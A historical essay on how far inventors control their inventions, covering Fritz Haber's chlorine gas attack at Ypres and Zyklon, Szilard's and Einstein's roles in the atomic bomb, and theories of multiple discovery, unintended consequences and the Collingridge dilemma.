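By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in. Haber later explained that machine guns and artillery killed men in the open but could not reach them behind a bank of earth, while gas could. The German army first tried an irritant powder and then tear gas shells, which failed on the Russian front in January 1915 because the liquid did not evaporate in the cold.

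Chlorine attacks the lungs and can kill. It is heavier than air, so it sinks into trenches, and the German chemical industry already made it in bulk. Historians disagree about who had the idea of releasing it from cylinders. According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz* (2017), Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, proposed it to Haber. Friedrich credits Haber with the initiative for chemical warfare. In both accounts, Haber then became its driving force. He recruited scientists for the new gas troops, including the future Nobel laureates James Franck, Otto Hahn and Gustav Hertz, and served on the staff of the colonel who commanded them. On 2 April he rode into a test cloud and injured himself.

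The troops dug 5,730 steel cylinders into about six kilometres of the front near Ypres, in Belgium, then waited for the right wind and had to call off seven attempts. At about six in the evening on 22 April 1915, with Haber present, they opened the valves and released some 150 tons of chlorine, which drifted into trenches held mainly by French and Algerian soldiers without gas masks.

Nobody made a reliable count of the victims, because the survivors fled, the Germans overran the ground, and those killed by the gas lay among those killed in the fighting that followed. One common estimate is about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured. Wartime reports put the dead at 5,000, and KIT still writes of thousands. The lower estimate seems safer.

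The attack opened a wide gap in the Allied line, and the Germans captured about sixty guns. They could not go much further because darkness was close and the high command, doubting that the gas would work, had kept too few troops in reserve to follow it. Canadian and other Allied soldiers closed the gap over the next few days. The Germans could not surprise the Allies again on the same scale, because the Allies soon issued masks and before long had gas of their own. The wind in Flanders also blew mostly from the west, towards the German lines.

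Haber moved on to gas shells. His institute in Berlin grew to about 1,500 people by 1917, working on masks as well as poisons. From 1917, according to 1914-1918-online, the Germans combined lethal gas with an irritant meant to make men take off their masks. By the end of the war, between a quarter and a half of German shells contained gas, depending on the source. Friedrich puts the total for all armies at about 90,000 dead and 1.3 million injured, and thinks gas brought little advantage to either side.

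Haber intended the gas to disable or kill the men in the opposite trench, since the plan required it, but his larger aim was a German victory. In August 1914 he had written to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germany must beat its enemies and impose a peace that would prevent another such war for generations, a hope that recalls Nobel's belief in deterrence. He seems to have thought gas would help achieve this sooner. He never renounced gas, and argued in the 1920s that it was more humane than artillery. He cited an American report which found that only 3 or 4 per cent of gas casualties died, but that figure applied to armies with masks, which the men at Ypres did not have.

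His legal defence was also thin. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Haber said this gave him no reason to object, and gas cylinders are not projectiles. But the Hague rules also banned poison and poisoned weapons in general. His complaint that France had gone to war with tear-gas rifle grenades was stronger, although the grenades did very little harm.

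Haber's statements after the war should be read with particular caution. In October 1923 he told a committee of the German parliament that only ignorant people could believe rumours that Germany was still working on poison gas. According to Friedrich, Germany had been running a secret chemical weapons programme since 1919, partly in the Soviet Union, under Haber's guidance.

### The death of Clara Immerwahr

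Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, took her own life at their house in Berlin about ten days after the attack at Ypres. She was one of the first women in Germany to earn a doctorate in chemistry. Plays, films and many articles portray her death as a protest against her husband's work on gas weapons.

Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, may have killed herself in protest at his work on poison gas, but the evidence is poor. Friedrich traces the modern version of the story to a 1993 book by Gerit von Leitner, which he criticises for quoting statements of unknown origin and ignoring contrary sources. More recently discovered letters by the physicist Lise Meitner and by Edith Hahn, Otto Hahn's wife, suggest that Immerwahr felt neglected in her marriage. She had given up research, Haber had affairs, and two close friends had died, one of them in an explosion at Haber's institute in December 1914.

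Friedrich also relies on a letter Clara Immerwahr wrote to a Japanese chemist in early 1915, expressing patriotism and a wish to be useful to her country. The letter counts against the picture of her as an outspoken pacifist, but she wrote it about three months before the gas attack at Ypres, so it cannot show what she thought of the attack. Nobody knows why she killed herself. Friedrich works at the institute that now bears Haber's name and is fairly protective of him, yet he includes the horrors of gas warfare among the things that may have driven her to despair.

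### Zyklon

Hydrogen cyanide kills insects as well as people, and American fruit growers had been fumigating trees with it since the 1880s. During the First World War, moths were ruining flour in German mills and lice were spreading typhus among soldiers. In 1917 the government set up a pest control committee under Haber, whose staff already knew how to handle poisonous gases. In 1919 a new company, Degesch, which Haber helped found, took over the committee's work.

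Scientists from Haber's institute helped develop the first product called Zyklon, a liquid cyanide compound mixed with an irritant to warn people, who may not notice hydrogen cyanide until it is too late. In 1923, Haber told the parliamentary committee that people run away from an irritant before they have breathed enough to die, whereas hydrogen cyanide causes no discomfort and one could not die more pleasantly.

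Walter Heerdt of Degesch applied for the patent on Zyklon B in 1922; Haber did not invent it. Heerdt's method was to soak an absorbent material in liquid hydrogen cyanide, much as Nobel had soaked kieselguhr in nitroglycerin, and seal it in a tin. Opening the tin released the gas gradually. For nearly twenty years people used Zyklon B to fumigate ships, warehouses, barracks and clothing.

In 1933 a new law obliged Haber to dismiss the Jewish members of his staff. He came from a Jewish family himself, but his war service exempted him for the time being. He resigned in protest and left Germany that year. He died in Basel on 29 January 1934.

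In the late summer of 1941, SS men at Auschwitz used Zyklon B to kill a group of prisoners, many of them Soviet prisoners of war. They went on to use it in gas chambers there until 1944. They murdered about 1.1 million people at Auschwitz, around a million of them Jews, and killed most of the victims with this gas. They also used it at Majdanek and, on a smaller scale, at several other camps. Degesch supplied some of the poison without the warning irritant. The victims took minutes to die, in terror. The Nazis also murdered members of Haber's wider family in the camps.

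Haber's work helped to create the industry that made Zyklon B. The claim that the genocide depended on Zyklon B is much harder to defend. Without it, the men who planned the murders would have found other means. The SS killed people with engine exhaust at Treblinka, Sobibór and Bełżec, and German units shot well over a million Jews.

Friedrich writes that Haber never anticipated the use of chemical weapons against civilians. That may be true of the war years, but it is harder to believe of the 1920s, when Spain dropped mustard gas on the population of the Rif, in northern Morocco, with the help of Hugo Stoltzenberg, a chemist who had worked under Haber. Even if Haber expected such attacks, nothing suggests that he foresaw the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

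### How much was in Haber's hands

Without Haber, someone else would probably have developed high-pressure ammonia synthesis before long. The French chemist Henri Le Chatelier patented the idea in 1901 but dropped it after his apparatus exploded, and Nernst made ammonia under pressure before Haber did. A delay of five or ten years seems more likely than one of fifty. Even a short delay would have mattered a good deal in the war, because BASF would not have had a working factory in 1914.

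Haber lost control of the process soon after he demonstrated it in 1909. BASF took out the main German patent in its own name, and he held back some of his results for more than three years because the firm wanted them secret. BASF could not keep the process to itself either. Haber noted in his Nobel lecture that by 1920 Georges Claude in France was planning to work at 1,000 atmospheres, and Italian engineers had started using their own version.

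Haber had more say over the explosives, since he helped arrange the contract that paid for them. But Fischer and Bosch were already pressing for the same thing, and the army needed the acid too badly to let the matter drop if he had refused. He died seven years before the killings at Auschwitz and had no say in them.

Haber had a great deal of influence over which gases the German army used and when, but he could not decide how the generals would use them, which makes his power hard to define. Other German chemists had started on chemical weapons before he joined them, so his refusal would not have kept gas out of the war, though it might well have made the German programme slower and smaller. In 1917 his institute had mustard gas ready. He advised the high command to use it only if Germany could win before the Allies learned to make it, which he thought would take them about a year. The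 army began firing it that July, and by the following summer the French were using it against the Germans.

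## Einstein, Szilard and the atomic bomb, 1933 to 1955

Albert Einstein's role in the atomic bomb was to sign a letter. He did not invent the bomb or work on it, and until July 1939 he had not thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard (1898–1964) had a much larger role. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933, spent years trying to keep it secret, drafted most of Einstein's letter, helped design the first reactor, and in 1945 tried to limit how the United States used the weapon.

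### What E = mc² explains

In 1946 *Time* magazine put Einstein on its cover in front of a mushroom cloud marked with his equation. *Crossroads*, the article inside, called him the father of the bomb because he had started American bomb research and because E = mc² had made the bomb theoretically possible. The first claim is greatly exaggerated and the second is misleading.

The equation gives the energy (E) that corresponds to a mass (m), where c is the speed of light. Because c is so large, a tiny mass corresponds to a great deal of energy. The Hiroshima bomb turned about 0.7 grams of mass into energy:

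0.0007 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² ≈ 6.3 × 10¹³ joules

That is the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT. But the equation applies equally to a coal fire, which also loses a minute amount of mass, and it does not show how to release energy on the scale of a bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, says the equation explains about as much about atomic bombs as Newton's laws do about ballistic missiles.

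Physicists can calculate the energy released by fission without Einstein's equation, E = mc². When a uranium nucleus splits, the two halves are both positively charged and repel each other, and the energy of that repulsion is nearly the same as the equation gives. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, who worked out what was happening to the uranium at Christmas 1938, calculated the energy both ways and found that the answers agreed. The experiments that led to this discovery grew out of research on radioactivity that had begun before Einstein published his equation in 1905. Wellerstein thinks the experiments would have gone ahead in much the same way without him.

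### The chain reaction and a secret patent

A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and it can get inside. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three new neutrons usually fly out. Some escape, and atoms absorb others without splitting. If, on average, more than one neutron from each split splits another nucleus, the reaction grows.

Suppose each nucleus that splits causes two more to split. After 80 doublings, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei have split. That is a little under a kilogram of uranium, roughly the amount that split over Hiroshima. In a bomb this takes less than a millionth of a second. In a reactor, the operators keep the average at one further split per nucleus, so the reaction continues at a steady rate.

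Szilard said that the idea of a chain reaction came to him in September 1933 as he crossed a street in London. Nobody yet knew that uranium could split, and he did not know which element might work, but he applied for a British patent in June 1934. His examples included beryllium, which does not work, and some relied on a heavier kind of neutron that nobody had shown to exist. Nuclear Weapon Archive calls him the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, which goes too far, since nobody could have built a bomb from his patent.

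Szilard wanted his patent kept secret, whereas inventors usually publish theirs in return for a temporary monopoly they can profit from. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, he hoped to prevent harmful uses and offered the idea to the British government for free. The War Office was not interested, but the Admiralty took over the patent in 1936 and kept it secret. The Patent Office did not publish it until 1949.

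The secret British patent gave Szilard very little control. It had no force in Germany or France, and hiding it did not stop other physicists from having the same idea. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. In taped interviews published after his death in *The Intellectual Migration*, he explained that he could not make the process work. In Berlin that same week, Otto Hahn, who had served in Haber's gas troops, and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that revealed the splitting of uranium, or fission. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram to cancel his withdrawal.

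### An attempt at secrecy

As soon as Szilard heard that fission had been discovered, he wrote that it might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy. He decided to find out whether fission released neutrons and, if it did, to keep this from the Germans.

Szilard first had to persuade Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist newly arrived at Columbia University in New York. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote when you might die of it. On 2 February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, proposing that physicists in France, Britain and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission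 was found to release neutrons.

Szilard had no job at Columbia and no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of it. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to a journal and asked it to delay publication. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority.

Then Joliot's group published its own results in *Nature*. Szilard still wanted the Americans to withhold theirs, arguing that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. Szilard had also told a physicist in Illinois about the work in confidence. The head of the Columbia physics department decided to publish, partly because this physicist already seemed to know about the work, so there was apparently no secret left to keep.

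### Drafting the letter

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that a chain reaction would probably work in a mixture of uranium and graphite. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium than fast ones, and graphite slows them down without absorbing many. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, began to worry that Germany would buy up the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so the two drove to Long Island, where he was spending the summer, to ask for his help.

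Einstein understood the danger quickly. He did not want to trouble the queen but agreed to write to a Belgian minister he knew, and Wigner suggested giving the State Department a chance to object first. Meanwhile, a friend sent Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew President Roosevelt. Sachs told him to bypass the departments and go straight to the White House, and offered to deliver a letter himself. According to the FDR Library's *Einstein Letter*, the physicists chose Einstein to sign it because he was famous and had met the Roosevelts.

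Szilard went back to Long Island with the Hungarian physicist Edward Teller. Szilard remembered drafting the letter himself and sending Einstein a short version and a long one. Einstein preferred the long one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, who says that Einstein was deeply involved in writing and revising the letter. Both accounts can be right, because Einstein dictated a version in German during the visit and Szilard then wrote the English text.

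In a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though much less certain. One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

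Einstein's requests in the letter were modest. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to stay in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by raising money from private donors and borrowing equipment from industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the letter as a call for the United States to start work on nuclear weapons immediately, but its copy contains no such request.

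### The Uranium Committee

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, before Sachs had seen the president. The Library of Congress says he waited for a proper meeting because he feared Roosevelt would otherwise overlook the letter. By early October Szilard and his friends had almost given up on him. Sachs met Roosevelt on 11 October. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* says Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, but was persuaded at breakfast the next morning. Sachs credited the change to a story he told Roosevelt about Napoleon turning away the inventor of the steamship. Sachs himself is the source for this explanation, which is very flattering to him.

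In a letter dated 19 October, Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and Navy each had one member. The board met two days later. The physicists had planned to ask only for official approval, which would help them raise funds elsewhere, but the subject of money came up, and Szilard said he needed about $2,000 for graphite and perhaps $6,000 in all.

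Colonel Adamson, the Army's representative, replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale, not weapons, won wars in the end. Wigner politely said that if this was so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have their $2,000.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the initial $6,000 in funding as modest. The whole project eventually cost about $2 billion. The $6,000 did not arrive until the spring of 1940. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring.

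In February 1940 Szilard wrote a paper explaining how to set up a chain reaction in graphite and uranium, and told Einstein he would publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. The threat was odd, since he had begged everyone else to keep quiet and had asked the journal to hold the paper back. Einstein passed the message on in March, and the committee met again in April. In another letter that month, which Hypertextbook reproduces in part, Einstein pressed for faster work on a larger scale.

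Szilard then had his one real success with secrecy. After Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbed, Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department took Szilard's side. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing the American figure might have led the Germans to reconsider graphite. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the German programme had many other problems.

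The American work stopped again in June 1940. Briggs feared an embarrassing congressional investigation if the funded research failed, and Szilard and Fermi were not American citizens, so he dissolved the group of scientists advising his committee. After a reorganisation put the engineer Vannevar Bush in charge of war research, Columbia received a $40,000 contract, and Szilard went on the payroll in November.

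### How much the letter changed

The decisive push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made from uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would need at most a few kilograms, which an aircraft could easily carry. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. In the summer of 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

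Britain sent its findings to Briggs, who locked them in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to America in August 1941, discovered this and began persuading more energetic people to act. Wellerstein writes that Bush and several leading physicists then took the uranium work away from Briggs's committee, which had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. By late 1942 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, was under way.

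Accounts differ on what Einstein's letter achieved. The Nuclear Museum has no doubt that it was vital, because Roosevelt quickly set up the Uranium Committee. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without it. He argues that other people had already told Roosevelt about fission, that a similar committee might have started anyway, and that the actual committee had failed to convince anyone by early 1941. Time's *The Year of Dr. Einstein* calls the letter's precise effect unclear, a much more cautious view than the magazine's 1946 cover story took.

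Wellerstein seems closer to the truth, but the letter did lead to funding for the first graphite. Szilard had already asked a large carbon company to lend him some, and it had refused. The graphite experiments led to the first working reactor, in Chicago in December 1942, and then to the reactors that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Without the letter, this research might have been delayed by some months. Even that could have mattered a great deal, because the first test took place on 16 July 1945 and Japan surrendered a month later, so a bomb ready the following winter might not have killed anyone in that war.

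The American government encouraged the story that gave Einstein a bigger role in the bomb. Wellerstein reports that officials slipped Einstein's letter into early copies of the Smyth Report, the official account of the project. Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world and a well-known pacifist, so his support made the bomb much easier to justify.

Einstein had no part in the project. In July 1940 the Army refused him the security clearance he needed to work on it, citing his pacifism and his politics. In late 1941 Bush considered asking him to help with separating uranium by diffusion, but did not pursue it. Wellerstein says this was because officials thought Einstein politically unreliable and because his approach to physics did not suit practical problems. The Navy was less strict and hired him as a consultant on conventional explosives.

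### Trying to steer the bomb in 1945

By early 1945 the Allies knew that Germany had no atomic bomb and was about to lose the war, so the reason for Einstein's letter had gone. Szilard now worried about a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, which using the bomb on Japan might help start. He asked Einstein for another letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 25 March. Secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling him what it was about, so Einstein could write only that Szilard was concerned about poor contact between the scientists and the cabinet. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* says that Einstein was helping a mission to prevent the bomb's use, but he probably did not know about that aim.

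Roosevelt died on 12 April, before the letter reached him. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to see James Byrnes, who was soon to become Secretary of State. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with and Congress would expect results for the $2 billion spent. Szilard left the meeting very depressed.

The next attempt came from James Franck, another of the scientists Haber had recruited for gas warfare in 1915. Franck had joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago on condition that he could put his views to someone senior before the government decided to use the bomb. In June 1945 he chaired a committee that included Szilard and advised against a surprise attack on Japan. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of many countries. The committee argued that America could not keep its secrets for long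 and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, wrote in an attached note that the report left out the lives a quick end to the war might save. A few days later Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

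In July Szilard circulated a petition, signed by seventy scientists, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held on to it until 1 August. By then the order to drop the bombs had been in force for a week. The petition stayed in Stimson's office, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

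Not all the scientists agreed with Szilard. In a July 1945 poll of 150 of them in Chicago, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender, and 26 per cent wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers. Only 2 per cent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war entirely. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year.

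### What Einstein said he regretted

Einstein did regret signing the letter, but he did not regret his physics, and he usually defended his reason for signing. In his best-known remark, printed in *Newsweek* in March 1947, he said he would not have helped if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Later writers word the ending differently, but in each version he regrets acting on a mistaken belief about Germany. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has him saying he would never have lifted a finger, and *Time* has him saying he would have done nothing for the bomb.

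Einstein's strongest statement of regret comes from Linus Pauling, a chemist and peace campaigner who visited him in Princeton in November 1954. According to Pauling, Einstein said that he made "one great mistake" in his life when he signed the letter recommending atom bombs. Popular Science's *Einstein's letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction* wrongly says that Einstein wrote this in his own diary. Madan's *Einstein's mistake* explains that Pauling made a note outside the house after the visit and later copied it into his diary. Oregon State University's *Ava Helen and Linus Pauling Papers, 1873-2013* lists Pauling's small diary for 1954 among the contents of his safe.

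The remark is therefore second-hand, and Pauling, who reported it, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. But he wrote it down at once and included a part that did not help his cause. Einstein added that there was some justification, because the Germans might have made the bombs. People who quote the remark often leave this out. The wording also overstates the letter, in which Einstein had not recommended making bombs. Either Einstein misremembered the letter or Pauling shortened what he said.

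In 1952 Katsu Hara, the editor of the Japanese magazine *Kaizō*, asked Einstein why he had cooperated in producing the bomb when he knew how destructive it would be. Einstein wrote back that his part was "a single act", signing the letter. He had known that success would be dreadfully dangerous for humanity, but saw no other way out while the Germans might be working on the same problem. He also called killing in war no better than murder, but he was explaining his decision more than apologising for it. In later letters to Seiei Shinohara, a Japanese philosopher who had criticised him, Einstein defended the use of force against an enemy determined to destroy him and his people.

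*Time* also reports that he apologised in tears to the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa. That may well have happened, but the magazine names no witness.

Other famous quotations are less reliable. Einstein supposedly said that he would have torn up his formula in 1905 if he had foreseen Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This usually circulates without a letter, interview or date to support it, and it would have been a strange thing for him to say, because the formula had little to do with building the bomb. Today in Science History's *Albert Einstein Quotes* lists his supposed wish to have become a watchmaker as a misquotation. He did write in 1954 that if he were young again he would rather be a plumber or a peddler than a scientist, but he was complaining about the lack of intellectual freedom in McCarthy's America.

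Einstein also helped to spread the doubtful story that Alfred Nobel created his prizes to atone for inventing such powerful explosives. He told it at a Nobel dinner in New York in December 1945, and said that physicists now felt a similar responsibility.

### What the two men could decide

Einstein's letter probably changed the date of the bomb by months at most. Szilard had more effect, because he worked out the graphite reactor design early and pushed for it when Fermi was in no hurry. But he was not indispensable either, since the French and American groups discovered that fission releases neutrons within weeks of each other.

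Einstein and Szilard wanted to make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with an atomic bomb. Germany never came close to building one and surrendered ten weeks before the first American test, so the American bomb played no part in preventing a German monopoly. The United States then used the bomb against Japan, which neither man had asked for in 1939.

Szilard's best chance of stopping or delaying the bomb came in the first weeks of 1939, when only a few laboratories were looking for the neutrons that could sustain a chain reaction. He needed all of them to agree to keep their results secret, and Joliot refused. After that, the US government paid for the work and owned the results. In 1943 Szilard sold it his rights in the reactor for about $15,000. Scientists could still leave the project, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had no serious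 bomb programme, but the work continued without him.

After the war, Einstein's only influence over nuclear weapons came from his fame. In 1946 he became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which he and Szilard had founded. The National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein* describes the committee's efforts to educate the public about nuclear weapons and promote international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In April 1955, about a week before he died, Einstein signed a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that urged governments to settle their disputes without war. Rotblat also signed it, and from 1957 he helped run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss arms control.

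## Why inventions escape their inventors: explanations from 1922 to 2004

### Inventions with several inventors

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list included sunspots, which four astronomers noticed in 1611, calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out, and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at. Ogburn argued that inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so an invention becomes likely once its parts are available. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat. Nobody could build a working aeroplane until there were light, powerful engines.

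In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He also noticed that people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, kept rediscovering versions of this idea.

If Ogburn and Merton are right, an inventor mostly makes an invention arrive sooner than it otherwise would have. Suppose an invention saves 1,000 lives a year and the next inventor was four years behind. Over a century the invention saves 100,000 lives, but only about 4,000 of them would have been lost without the first inventor.

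The 1922 list is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Some of the discoveries it counts as duplicates were made far apart in time. It includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered in 1900, so relying on someone else to make the same discovery would have meant waiting 35 years. And as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list of examples can show that independent discovery happens but not how often. Counting the inventions that only one person made would not show how often either, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known.

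Clancy looks instead at research that tried to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. They were presumably about halfway through on average, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 per cent for a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared databank before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first involved only about 0.02 per cent of patents, though this figure must leave out many rivals who gave up when they heard they were too late.

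Small differences in the yearly chance that somebody else makes a discovery have a large effect over time. If that chance is 3 per cent, the chance that nobody else makes the discovery in twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the chance falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Clancy suggests that important ideas may be closer to the higher rate, because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Discoveries are most likely to depend on one person when nobody could see their importance beforehand. Fertiliser, smokeless powder and nuclear energy were obviously important, and Haber, Nobel and Szilard all had rivals close behind them.

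Most inventions also seem to arrive fairly soon after they become possible. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, reached this conclusion by using AI to estimate when each of a large number of inventions first became possible. But a short delay can matter a great deal. If the atomic bomb had been ready a few months later, the Second World War would probably have ended without it.

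The second inventor may also produce a different version. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, one of the pairs in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, both patented the integrated circuit in 1959. Kilby joined the parts of his first circuit with fine gold wires, while Noyce's design used metal lines on the silicon's surface, which made it far easier to mass-produce. Without Noyce, microchips would still have been invented, but cheap ones might have taken longer to arrive.

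Being first can also decide who owns an invention. Western Union owned the rights to Elisha Gray's telephone, and according to (Roughly) Daily (2025) its legal fight with Alexander Graham Bell's company cost millions of dollars before ending in Bell's favour in 1879. Bell's lead of a few hours at the patent office therefore probably affected who ran the telephone business much more than whether people had telephones.

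### Merton's five reasons for surprise

Multiple discovery explains why an inventor's refusal to go ahead may change little, but not why inventors who do go ahead are so often surprised by the results. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Merton had given five reasons why people who act with a purpose get results they did not expect.

The simplest explanation is ignorance. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues proposed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Nobody knew at the time that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked this out in 1974.

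People also make errors, and Merton thought they were especially prone to assume that what worked before would work again. Reports of success in Puerto Rico encouraged sugar scientists to release cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. But the Australian beetles spent much of their time out of the toads' reach, and the toads ate other things and spread across northern Australia.

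Merton's third reason, the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they do not consider the others. Midgley is again an example. In 1921 he found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley himself had to take time off to recover from lead poisoning, but he and his employers kept promoting the fuel. They had so many reasons to look into the harm to health that it is hard to call it unforeseen.

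The fourth reason is that people sometimes do what their values require without asking what will follow. Merton took his example from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Protestants worked hard and lived frugally because they thought God wanted them to. This made some of them rich, and wealth then weakened the frugal way of life.

Finally, a public prediction can change what people do and so prevent itself from coming true. Merton's example was Karl Marx, whose prediction that workers would grow poorer under capitalism encouraged them to form unions, which helped raise their wages. William Crookes's 1898 warning of a wheat shortage may have worked the same way, since it encouraged chemists to look for new sources of nitrogen.

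Merton did not say how common each of these was, so his list is more useful for sorting cases than for predicting them. He also warned that people revise their intentions after the event, like the rider thrown from a horse who says he was simply dismounting. Conversely, an inventor whose work turns out badly may remember nobler aims than he had.

Better foresight would help with most of Merton's five problems, but it cannot give an inventor control. Szilard saw in January 1939 that fission might lead to atomic bombs, yet he could not persuade other physicists to keep their results secret.

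### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued that when a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

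One of Collingridge's examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Limiting cars would have been much easier then than now, but the commissioners had no way to know about smog or traffic jams. Since then, people have built suburbs that are hard to live in without a car, and millions of jobs have come to depend on making, fuelling and repairing cars. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Even if cars were proven to be a mistake, people would have to be persuaded to rebuild their towns before they could give them up.

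Studying a technology more closely at the start can't reveal all its effects, because some depend on what people later do with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that effects often become clear only after people have deployed a technology widely and built it into their social and economic arrangements. A chemist could have spent years testing the first CFC refrigerator for leaks and toxicity without learning what millions of them would do to the ozone layer.

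Collingridge therefore put less faith in prediction than in making mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, such as keeping alternatives available, choosing designs that perform almost as well if someone has made a mistake, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. A country can more easily close a power station that turns out to be dangerous if it has a hundred small ones than if two giant ones supply most of its electricity. These are good suggestions for governments and companies, but inventors often have no say in such decisions.

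Late control can still succeed. In 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published their warning, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it. Conditions were unusually good, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes were being developed. Phasing out leaded petrol took much longer. Algeria, the last country to sell it for ordinary cars, stopped in 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery. Midgley had died in 1944, long before either decision.

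The dilemma also assumes that someone who knew enough could control a technology early on. This is reasonable when one company or government has the technology to itself. The assumption fits the atomic bomb badly, because several laboratories were close to the same discovery and none of them could stop the others.

### Why it is hard to take knowledge back

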